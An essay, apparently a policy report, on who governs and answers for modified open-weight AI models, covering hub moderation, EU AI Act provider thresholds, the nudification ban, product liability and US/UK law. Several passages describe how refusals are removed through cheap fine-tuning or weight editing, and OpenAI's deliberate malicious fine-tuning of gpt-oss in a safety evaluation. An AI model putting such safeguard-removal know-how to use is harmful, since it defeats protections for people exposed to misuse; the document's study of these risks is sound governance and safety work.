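Hugging Face argues for light moderation first because models are dual-use, and a file doesn't show whether an attacker or a defender will download it. In its 2023 newsletter, the company rejected an "all-or-nothing" view of openness and argued for judging models by their origin, how their developers handle them and how people have used them. It also argued that open models let more people find and study harms, including those affected. Its emphasis on consent fits this approach, since the objection to an image adapter of a classmate is that she never agreed to it.

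The company's other main defence is its scale. Running the founders' 320 harmful requests on each of Hugging Face's 3 million models would cost $3 million, assuming $1 of computing per model, which a company of its size could probably afford. But reading the answers at 20 seconds each would keep about 3,000 people busy for a year. Although this estimate treats every model as a language model, it shows that careful human review of everything is unrealistic.

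Checking only popular models is far easier. The same reading for the 10,000 most-downloaded models would take about ten people a year, and it would cover the models most likely to matter. Searching model names for "offensive cyber" requires no reading. The hub's size is a good reason not to test a hobbyist's upload with 30 downloads, but it doesn't justify leaving up a model that its makers openly advertise for attacks.

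If hubs searched more, publishers would also learn to hide their models. The people who saved Civitai's models had already learned to use bland names, and a hub that removes honestly labeled models may end up hosting the same models under less informative names. That would make them harder for casual users to find, but also harder for researchers and moderators to count.

Test results wouldn't settle whether a hub should allow an uncensored model either. If the model answers 300 of 320 harmful requests, the hub has only confirmed what the publisher already stated in the model card. The policy would need a clearer rule, such as requiring gating for any capable model without refusals, or forbidding advertisements for attack tools while allowing security research. Publishers could then predict the outcome, and critics could check whether the company applied the rule evenly.

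Critics want the hub to act more often without waiting for a complaint. eSafety compares hosting platforms to app stores and calls them "gatekeepers". Transformer argues that a company worth billions shouldn't depend on journalists to find material that plainly breaks its rules. This criticism is strongest for models that make sexual images of real people, because they have identifiable victims and little legitimate use. It is weaker for general uncensored models, because security testers and novelists use those too, and the hub would have to guess the purpose of each download.

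### What Nvidia's purchase may change

NVIDIA will probably soon own Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026 it announced that it had agreed to buy the hub for $12,930,300,000. In the announcement, Huang promised to keep the hub open to every model builder and said that users wouldn't need NVIDIA's chips. He didn't say when the deal would be completed.

Huang also said that NVIDIA could help improve safety and model evaluation, but he didn't mention the content policy or removals. NVIDIA could easily pay for the ten readers in the example above, or supply the computing for automatic tests. The Australian penalty of A$49.5 million is unlikely to force the company to act, since it is less than 0.4% of the purchase price even before conversion to US dollars.

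NVIDIA's commercial interests conflict. It sells the chips used to train and run open models, so it gains when more people publish and download them. It is also the hub's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models there, so it would be setting the rules for its competitors as well as itself. If it removed a rival's model and kept a similar one of its own, people would suspect its motives, as they did with the two presidents' voices. But NVIDIA also has a bigger reputation to protect and more customers who might object to its name appearing above a nudification app.

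## What does the law ask of someone who modifies a model?

The founders have to follow the law wherever they offer their model, as well as any rules the hub sets for uploads. In the European Union, fine-tuning almost never gives a small team the legal duties of a model developer. Selling the fine-tuned model has greater legal consequences, because new EU rules due to apply from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product. A hotel guest who falls ill after following the assistant's advice could then claim compensation without proving that the founders were careless.

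### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops a broadly capable model and offers it in Europe under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published that July, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

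Uploading a model to a public hub counts as offering it in Europe, and the uploader, not the hub, is the potential provider. The rules apply only if the model is supplied as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free. The founders run a business, so their upload probably counts as commercial. A hobbyist who has no business and publishes a model may fall outside these rules.

The European Commission still gave the one-third figure in its published FAQ in April 2026, and the amendments to the Act that July did not change these duties. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

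### Five trillion tokens

Suppose the founders' base model, with its 8 billion parameters, went through 15 trillion tokens in training. At six operations per parameter per token, the original training took

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The table compares this with two fine-tuning runs that adjust all the weights.

| Training | Tokens processed | FLOP | Share of the original |
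|---|---|---|---|
| The founders' conversations, three passes | 15 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0001% |
| A much larger fine-tuning set | 300 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.002% |
| The Commission's line | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | 33% |
| The original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% |

The founders would have to train on their conversations a million times to reach the threshold. At the speed and $3 hourly price assumed earlier, that would cost about $2 million, or perhaps $500,000 if they used the chips very efficiently.

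The number of parameters is the same in both runs and cancels out, so a team that trains all the weights only has to compare the number of tokens. The Commission chose a relative test partly because a fixed number of FLOP would have covered people who modify large models but not those who make the same change to a small one.

Cursor, whose Composer 2 is derived from Kimi K2.5, is a rare example of a modifier that seems to exceed the Commission's threshold. The company said that only about a quarter of the total computation came from the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computation as the base model's developer, or about nine times the threshold.

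Some base developers don't publish enough for anyone to estimate their training computation. In that case the modifier uses a fixed line instead:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the Commission's rules class the base model as having systemic risk, which they presume above 10²⁵ FLOP
- 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models, which usually start at about 10²³ FLOP.

Each fixed threshold is a third of the minimum compute for its category, so it is normally lower than a third of the original model's actual training compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, a third of the actual compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier who couldn't estimate the original compute would face a threshold 63 times lower. That would still allow about 80 billion tokens of fine-tuning, far more than a small team is likely to use.

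Many popular small models may not count as general-purpose models under the Act. One with a billion parameters and 9 trillion training tokens took 5.4 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is below the usual threshold. The Commission can still count such a model if it is capable enough.

A small European startup is more likely to become a provider through its base developer's license. If the developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in Europe, but the startup builds it into a product and sells it there anyway, the startup becomes the provider of the model itself under the guidelines, however little it trained the model. It would then have to document pretraining it never saw, so it should check the license for such an exclusion before downloading a model.

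### What a provider has to do

A modifier who does cross the line mostly has to write things down, and only about the modification.

| Duty | What a modifier has to cover | Does an open-source release remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | the modification | yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | the modification | yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | the new training data | no |
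| Public summary of the training data | the new training data | no |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | the same as for any provider | yes |
| Safety duties for models with systemic risk | the whole modified model | no |

The duties in the last row are much heavier than the others. They include adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity. The provider also has to notify the Commission within two weeks and loses the open-source exemptions in the rows above.

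Those exemptions depend on the license. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and pass on the model free of charge, and the publisher must release the weights along with information on the architecture and use. A non-commercial license does not qualify, and neither does one that requires large companies to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama 3 license does above 700 million monthly users. A publisher that lets academics use a model for free but charges businesses also loses the exemptions.

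Some restrictions are compatible with the exemption. The Commission allows licenses to require attribution, so Moonshot's requirement that very large products display the name Kimi may be acceptable. It also allows proportionate limits on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights, so some responsible-AI licenses could qualify. Gating is allowed too, as long as the checks on users are reasonable and don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

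### The threshold misses removed refusals

Computation is a poor measure of how much safety a modification removes. Ten training examples or a few minutes of direct editing can remove most of a model's refusals, and both take far less than a third of the original computation. A company that spends millions of dollars teaching a model Finnish could exceed that threshold without making the model any more dangerous.

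The test also doesn't add up successive modifications. If five modifiers in a row each added 30% of the original computation, the last model would have had two and a half times as much training as the first, but none of the five would become a provider by this measure. The test also works poorly for merged models, because averaging the weights of two models takes almost no computation even when it combines their abilities.

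The Commission defends the fraction as only an indication. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, calls it a rule of thumb and treats how significant the change is as the core test. On that reading, someone who removes the refusals from a model with systemic risk could become its provider even if they used hardly any computation, because the change significantly increases the risk.

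That argument would be hard to win at present. The guidelines' section on modifiers contains no example of a provider who used little computation. The publisher of an uncensored model could also cite the Commission's answers, in which it described modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third threshold.

The guidelines may instead leave responsibility for modifications that need little training with the base model's developer. They put duties on those who train a model much further partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee what so much new training will do. But a provider can easily foresee that someone will remove a model's refusals. This suggests that the developer of a model with systemic risk should already account for that in its risk assessment, though the Commission doesn't say so explicitly.

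Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much with ordinary models either. Below the systemic-risk level, a new provider must provide documents about data and copyright, but none of its duties requires it to check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The founders would have more paperwork without making the guest with a nut allergy any safer. I think the Commission was right to spare small teams this paperwork, though its test does little to stop people from deliberately removing safeguards from the most capable models.

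### Rules that depend on use

The AI Act also regulates AI systems, meaning working products such as a chatbot with an interface. The rules for these systems don't depend on the amount of training.

The strictest rules for permitted systems apply to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing people's credit. The founders' hotel booking assistant isn't high-risk, but if a recruitment firm adapts it to rank applicants for hotel jobs, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It then has to manage the system's risks, document it and arrange human oversight. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses like recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

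The founders would have to give the recruitment firm documents, details of known faults and access for testing, unless they had clearly specified that nobody should turn their system into a high-risk one. They can avoid a lot of trouble by stating this in their terms and on the model card.

A company that supplies only a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing on what information and help it will provide. People who publish tools and components under an open-source license are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A recruitment firm would probably struggle to get such an agreement from a hobbyist who publishes under a pseudonym, so it would do better to choose a model from someone it can contact.

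Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can read, as far as this is technically feasible. Systems already on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The marking requirement affects the founders if they offer the assistant as a service. Short text replies are difficult to mark, and a user who runs only the weights can usually leave the mark out.

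Data protection law also applies. The founders' 5,000 conversations contain guests' names and phone numbers, so the founders need a lawful basis for training on them. If the published model can repeat those details, the founders may also have disclosed personal data to everyone who downloads it. For a team like theirs, this is a more immediate legal risk than the rules on general-purpose models.

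### Does the nudification ban reach a bare model file?

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Under the Digital Omnibus, which added both bans, a publisher breaks them in either of these situations:

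- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical modification, and the publisher hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small firms and startups, as Jarovsky explains. A startup with a turnover of €500,000 could therefore be fined up to €35,000.

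A nudification app on a hub is plainly an AI system, but it is much less clear whether an image adapter uploaded without any software is one. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amended Act, lists AI systems and general-purpose models separately in its opening rules. The Act's preamble states that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. An adapter can't generate images until somebody loads it on top of a base model in a suitable program, so its publisher can argue that the ban doesn't apply.

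There are also good arguments that the ban covers bare weights. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and both act on a model's weights. It also mentions open-source releases when it discusses what a provider can reasonably do after people get around the safeguards. Lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some open releases. However, an open-source release can be a complete app with its code, so this doesn't settle the question for bare weights.

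Commentators haven't settled it either. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), an article on a Swedish digital-rights site, makes two claims that are hard to reconcile. It says the ban doesn't obviously cover the distribution of weights, but also that anyone who fine-tunes an image model or makes an adapter for undressing people is providing a prohibited system, and that uploading the file is illegal.

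In October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) asked in *Targeted and Ignored* for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well, which suggests that they saw a gap. They had searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. Manipulated images of only eight were online at the time. Most of the other cases were requests, old search results or links to nudification tools. These can still hurt the people named, but they are weaker evidence of how many fakes exist.

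The Commission may answer this question soon. It is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Until it answers, someone who makes an adapter specifically to undress people in images would be foolish to rely on the distinction between a model and a system. Installing a program that loads the adapter takes a few minutes, so a court may give little weight to the adapter's lack of an interface.

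A general image model without safeguards is a harder case because its publisher doesn't intend it for nudification. The outcome then depends on what counts as significant technical modification and reasonable safeguards. The preamble takes account of how a provider distributes its system, so a publisher of open weights probably doesn't have to recall copies it can't reach. The publisher could still clean the training data, train the model to refuse and publish a corrected version after reports of misuse.

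An adapter trained on ordinary photographs of a former classmate could still break the ban, because many image models can draw nudes and the adapter supplies her likeness. Even if a woman agrees to intimate images of herself, the provider of a system intended to make them needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate her consent. A provider can do that through a hosted service, but an adapter has no built-in way to check who is using it.

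The ban probably does not cover private individuals who make such images on their own computers, although Alexandersson writes that it does. The restriction on use applies to a "deployer", and the Act's definition of that term excludes personal, non-professional activity. A case against an individual would more likely rest on national criminal law, and the Digital Omnibus allows such prosecutions.

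A publisher who wants to test an image model for child abuse material needs legal advice first. The ban allows such testing only where national law provides a defence, so a publisher with good intentions may still break the law.

### Who pays if the assistant causes harm

The revised Product Liability Directive, which now covers software, makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if they weren't negligent. EU countries have to apply it to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act for small businesses that build software, which is probably true for the hotel founders.

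The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The difference is easy to see in a hotel:

- The assistant tells a guest with a nut allergy that the soup is safe, and she ends up in hospital. She can claim against the founders if the product was defective.
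- It tells a guest to wash a wool coat at 90 degrees. He can claim for the coat, even if it cost only €200, because the directive drops the old €500 deduction for property damage.
- It quotes the wrong cancellation date, and a guest loses his deposit. The directive doesn't help him, though contract law might.

Because the founders sell the assistant under their own name, they are liable for the whole product, including faults that came with the base model. They can't use a disclaimer in their terms to avoid liability to an injured guest. They would struggle to recover any damages they pay from the base developer, because of the disclaimers in its license and the difficulty of suing a company abroad.

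The directive also treats someone as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it. For products without a more specific rule, a modification counts as substantial, broadly, if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. The directive has no computation threshold. Removing a model's refusals could meet this definition, while the founders' fine-tuning might not if the base developer expected people to adapt its model for customer service.

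A person who is liable only as a modifier has a defence if the fault lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. For example, someone who fitted new brakes to a car could use this defence if the car's old airbag was faulty. The defence is harder to use for a language model, because fine-tuning can change nearly all of the weights at once. The best evidence would be a comparison with the base model, like the one in the founders' test plan. If the base model gives the same dangerous answer to the same question, the modifier can at least argue that the fault was already there.

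Good records also help a company defend itself against a claim. Once the injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that never tested its model has little evidence to use in its defense.

People who develop or supply free and open-source software outside a commercial activity are exempt. A hobbyist who publishes an Apache-licensed derivative for free is therefore protected from these claims. If the founders build that derivative into their product, they are liable for it instead. The exemption is less certain for a large company that gives weights away to promote its paid services, because the release may count as commercial activity.

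The directive also affects the choice between hosting a model and releasing its weights. Januschewsky notes that manufacturers can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as they control the software. Hosting makes faults easier to correct, so the founders have less excuse for leaving them uncorrected.

These rules do not yet apply uniformly. Five days before the deadline, Austria's parliament had no government bill to implement the directive, according to Januschewsky. In a country that is late, an injured guest who sues a private company will generally have to rely on the old law until the new one is in place. The EU has also dropped a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for similar rules.

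### The United States and Britain

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers must report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers, and publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Fine-tuning compute is included in the total, but a modifier is a frontier developer only if its own training exceeds the limit. The founders' run was about 140 million times below that limit. A firm that just crossed the EU's threshold for an 8-billion-parameter model would still be about 400 times below it.

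An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, dealt with derivatives more directly. It would have treated a fine-tuned version as a new model if the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a base model that the bill already covered. Otherwise, the version would have remained a derivative, and the base model's developer would have kept duties related to it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a test based on size and cost could overlook smaller, equally dangerous models. The same objection applies to the EU's one-third test.

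Federal commitments on AI safety are voluntary promises by large developers. They don't bind startups or hobbyists who haven't signed them, and they set no test for derivative models. Shultz and colleagues point out that US federal law and UK law now require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours. This helps victims get images taken down, but it doesn't remove the models that made them. State laws on negligence and defective products may also apply to people who modify models, though courts have had little chance to consider model weights.

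Britain has gone further on models for making child sexual abuse images. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer an image generator made or adapted for that purpose, punishable by up to five years in prison. The definition includes electronic information as well as programs, so it avoids the EU's difficulty with bare model files. An adapter trained to produce such images would be covered even if the publisher supplied no software.

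The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do. A general image model isn't covered just because a criminal misuses it, but its training data or advertising could show that it was built for that use. The government later proposed letting authorised organisations test whether models can produce the illegal images. The proposal wouldn't protect a hobbyist who ran the same tests, and making or possessing the images was already a crime in Britain.

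The table shows where these rules leave three kinds of modifier. It assumes that the base developer hasn't excluded use in the EU.

| Rule | Hobbyist publishing open weights for free | Startup selling access to a lightly fine-tuned model | Firm above the EU's one-third line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties of a model provider | none | none | documents on the modification; safety duties if the base model has systemic risk |
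| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | only if the hobbyist offers a system for such a use | if it offers the system for such a use | the same as for the startup |
| EU nudification ban | unclear for a bare file | applies to the service | applies to its systems |
| EU product liability | none outside a commercial activity | injury, private property and private data | the same as for the startup |
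| California's SB 53 | none | none | only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP |
| UK offence in the Crime and Policing Bill | covers a purpose-built model file | covers a purpose-built model or service | the same as for the startup |

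## Who should answer for harm done with a derivative?

Under the EU's new product rules, the founders will have to compensate an injured guest even if the fault was already in the base model. People who build and study open models disagree about whether whoever modified the model should pay, and the best answer depends on how the harm happened.

### Cause, knowledge and cost

Suppose a teenager staying at a hotel asks its booking assistant how to make a firework. The base model would have refused, but the founders' version explains how, and he burns his hand.

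One reason to hold somebody responsible is that they caused the harm or controlled the change that led to it. Three companies caused this injury in a loose sense, since the boy would have had no answer if any one of the base model, the fine-tuning or the hotel's chat window had been missing. Only the founders controlled the change, because their training run turned a refusal into an answer.

Another reason to hold people responsible is that they knew of the danger, or could have known. The founders didn't know that their model had stopped refusing harmful requests, but researchers have warned about this since 2023, and a test would have shown it. The base developer may have known more than the founders did, especially if it had tried fine-tuning the model before release. If it kept the results to itself, it deserves some of the blame.

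A third approach asks who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. A precaution is worth taking if

B < p × L

where B is what it costs, L is the size of the loss, and p is how much the precaution lowers the chance of that loss. US lawyers know a version of this as the Hand formula, after a judge who proposed it in 1947. The founders' test plan costs $9 in computing and ten hours of reading, or about $509 if their time is worth $50 an hour. If it lowers the chance of a $200,000 injury by one percentage point, it saves $2,000 on average, so they should run it. The hotel might prevent the same injury for less, with a filter that turns away questions unrelated to a stay.

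Testing derivatives would cost the base developer more than it would cost each modifier. If the base model has 5,000 derivatives, testing them all would cost about $2.5 million, and the developer would have to find them first. But the developer can test for faults in the base model itself more cheaply than the modifiers can, because one test could replace 5,000 separate ones.

In the firework case, the founders controlled the change, the base developer may have known most about the danger, and the hotel could perhaps have prevented the injury at the lowest cost. A comparison of prevention costs also has to leave out people whom no rule will influence. A criminal can prevent his crime at no cost, by not committing it, but the threat of a lawsuit won't stop someone nobody can find.

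### Three options for governments

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, compare three ways for governments to deal with the added risks from modifying a model. They define "downstream developers" as anyone who changes another developer's model, including people who fine-tune it through an online service or build software around it. They assume that governments will regulate base developers in some way.

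A government could require modifiers themselves to register, test the modified model, restore weakened safeguards or report incidents. Without such duties, a modifier could undo a safeguard that the law had required the base developer to install, and the regulator would have no power to act. Registration would also let governments identify modifiers.

The strongest objection is that there are too many modifiers and they are too different. The active language models on Hugging Face were published by more than 90,000 accounts. A startup might abandon its product because of the paperwork, while an anonymous hobbyist might ignore the rule. Modifiers may also know too little about the base model to judge the risk, although Williams and colleagues note that someone with the weights can investigate more than a customer of an online service can.

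Alternatively, a government could require base developers to limit the risks of modification. Developers might have to test what a modifier could do with the model, leave a safety margin for modifications, say which changes are dangerous, vet customers and monitor the data those customers train on. This would put the work on a few companies with money and staff, many of which already do some of it for their hosted models.

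Vetting and monitoring only work while the developer controls access, and Williams and colleagues accept that many of these duties would be impractical for open models. If the law required them anyway, a developer might have to keep its weights private. A company might also get around the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent is not allowed to do.

The remaining option is to add no new rules. Governments would publish voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law, the law on compensating people for harm, applies to modifiers. This puts little burden on modifiers who do no harm, and courts can deal with dangers that lawmakers didn't foresee. Official guidance might also help a court decide what reasonable care means for a two-person startup. But somebody has to be hurt before they can claim compensation. They then have to find the modifier and prove that carelessness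 caused the injury, usually with little information about the model. If the modifier is a student with no money, even a successful claimant may receive nothing.

Williams and colleagues recommend combining the options. They want guidance in any case, and they expect that rules requiring base developers to limit the risks of modification will be necessary. Duties for modifiers may follow if modified models keep causing serious harm despite these measures. In March 2025 they found verifiable examples of such harm "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to trace an injury to a particular modification. The evidence has since become stronger in at least one area. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

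The paper sketches a narrow set of rules for modifiers, in case they are needed. The rules would cover a modifier only if the base model is itself regulated and the modifier either significantly altered its safeguards "intentionally or knowingly" or had other reasons to believe that the risk had become unacceptable. Anyone covered would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control. A base developer could exempt its modifiers by showing that the model is harmless even without safeguards.

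I think this is a better test than the EU's one-third line, because it covers somebody who removes a model's refusals in minutes. Spending is also a poor guide to ability. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the cheap improvements studied raised a model's scores by more than a fivefold increase in training would have. Fine-tuning for these improvements typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

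However, the word "knowingly" could give teams a reason not to test. The rule would cover a team that tests its derivative, finds the refusals gone and publishes anyway, but it might not cover a team that never tests. Extending the rule to what a reasonable team would have checked would remove this incentive.

### Who does which task

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, has published voluntary guidance that lists fifteen measures for open models and names the parties that should lead on each. Several measures have more than one leader.

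| Party | Measures it leads on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | 12 | filter training data, test for misuse, release in stages, write guidance for modifiers |
| Application developer | 6 | filter answers, watch for misuse, act against users who break the rules |
| Hub | 5 | moderate models, take reports of incidents, decide when to stop hosting a model |
| Modifier | 1 | add safety measures for the particular use |

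Modifiers have a supporting role in seven more, including testing and preserving the base model's safeguards. The founders have more to do than the last row shows. They also sell the assistant to hotels, which makes them application developers, so they lead on six measures.

Partnership on AI also suggests that hubs could review the documentation for certain models before accepting an upload, including checking whether anyone has tested the model properly. It warns that such reviews might make a hub a publisher instead of a neutral platform, and would work badly for people who upload frequent small revisions.

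The list assigns tasks, but it doesn't determine who is to blame or who pays if a base developer skips one of its twelve and a guest is hurt. A court or an insurer can still use the list to get an idea of what a careful company in each position would have done.

### Testing a modified version before release

Base developers usually publish test results for the version of the model they release. A more useful test for an open model measures what someone could turn it into. OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025.

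*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers made deliberately dangerous copies of the larger gpt-oss model and kept them private. They trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They had in mind a skilled attacker who could spend more than a million dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

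The refusal rate fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability. In biology, the modified model did slightly better than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored an average of three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek-R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training made little difference, and no model the team tested could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

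According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that even the modified model had not reached the "High" level of danger. In biology, a model at that level can meaningfully help novices create known threats. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The study could have overstated or understated the risk from gpt-oss, and OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same dangerous training, so gpt-oss probably added less to what was already available than the scores suggest. But they also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

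The reassurance also applied only to the models of its time. The researchers warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers found that the open model GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack programs by itself.

In July 2026 the US startup Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which gives the results of a similar exercise for the company's open-weight Inkling models. The company reports that copies trained to comply with harmful requests were no more dangerous than existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested the original models. The company describes training the copies to comply but does not mention training them in dangerous subjects, which OpenAI did, so its results are weaker evidence about an attacker who wants to add new skills.

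Both companies relied partly on a comparison with models already available, which is open to the objection that small increases add up. Such a test is still worth requiring, because the developer learns what its model can do without refusals while it can still keep the weights private. After the test, the developer can't plausibly say that it didn't foresee the risk.

### Leaving dangerous material out

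A modifier can easily remove a model's refusals, but adding knowledge the model never had is much harder, so some base developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by an international group of scientists, cites a 2025 study in which a model pretrained without text related to biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biological abilities through fine-tuning as models protected after pretraining.

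The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that it also removed many harmless documents. Casper and O'Brien also worked on the filtering study, so they are partly assessing their own method.

Filtering worked less well for OpenAI, which filtered hazardous biology text from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained on the full datasets. This doesn't contradict the other study, because halving a dataset is much milder than removing a subject. If 1,000 documents explain a technique, 500 are probably still enough to teach it.

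Filtering seems to work best when a developer can leave a whole field of science out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that it doesn't give lasting protection against toxic language or make refusals more durable. It is also unclear how to filter out hacking without losing the knowledge that defenders need. Tse and colleagues point out that a user can give the missing information back to the model, for example by connecting it to a search engine, but they still rate filtering as one of the most durable defences available.

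### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers have also tried to train safeguards that survive fine-tuning, with weak results so far. The Singapore statement reports that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. For comparison, the founders' harmless run of 5,000 conversations, with three passes and sixteen conversations per step, takes about 940 steps. Hostile training targets the safeguard directly, so the two aren't equivalent, but several hundred steps is not much work. Casper and colleagues expect that enough training will undo the safeguards on any model, and that developers can only hope to make this expensive.

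The methods are also hard to compare because researchers have used different attacks, assumptions and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests. Until developers adopt something like it, a modifier or regulator should be sceptical of a developer's claim that its safeguards are tamper-resistant. Even a modest improvement could help the founders, though, because they aren't trying to remove safeguards. One that survived 940 steps of training on hotel conversations would have prevented the burned hand.

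### Telling modifiers what they need to know

The easiest measure for base developers is better documentation. Williams and colleagues want them to publish the model's known limits, say which modifications are risky, number their versions clearly and recommend tests for the modified model. The founders would gain most from two lines on the model card, one warning that fine-tuning may weaken refusals and one linking to the prompts the developer used to test refusals.

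Some developers test their models well but document them poorly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Inkling's model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from US laboratories, and he found almost nothing of interest in its separate document on training data. A modifier who wanted to know what the model had learned about food allergies, for example, would have to test it with prompts.

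Better model cards can't settle who is responsible. Chae and colleagues see cards as a way to pass on information, and they rely on use policies to set limits and on licenses to make those limits binding. But a card does affect what a modifier could have known, and a team that ignored a plain warning has a worse excuse than one that never received it.

### Trying the options on three cases

| Case | Who controlled the change or fault | Who could have known | Who can prevent the harm most cheaply |
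|---|---|---|---|
| The support model loses its refusals by accident | the founders | the founders, by testing | the founders or the hotel |
| A hobbyist removes refusals and a stranger misuses a copy | the hobbyist, then the stranger | both, and the base developer in general terms | depends on how capable the model is |
| A hidden flaw in the base model surfaces in a derivative | the base developer | the base developer, and modifiers after a warning | the base developer |

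**An accidental loss of refusals.** The founders should answer for most of the boy's injury because they controlled the training and could have found the problem for about $500. The hotel should bear a share if, for example, it switched off a filter the founders supplied. The base developer's share is small if it warned modifiers about fine-tuning, and larger if it advertised the model as safe to customise.

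Existing liability law suits this case fairly well, because the injured person can find the company and a comparison with the base model would show what changed. The narrow rule that Williams and colleagues sketch would probably not apply, because the founders didn't knowingly alter any safeguards and a model this small might not be regulated at all. The founders would benefit more from guidance on which tests a court would expect.

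Suppose a hobbyist publishes an uncensored version of an open model, a redistributor converts it to another format, and a stranger uses the copy to write ransomware that locks a clinic's files. The stranger is guilty of a crime, but the clinic may never find him. The hobbyist deliberately removed the model's safeguards, though he didn't know who would use the result. His defence that the stranger would have used another model is weak if his was much more capable than any uncensored model already available.

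The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, so a rule on modifiers could prevent some misuse even if experts ignored it. But the regulator would need to identify the hobbyist, who may publish under a false name from another country. Hubs are better placed to act than a court, because they can at least remove the page and close the account.

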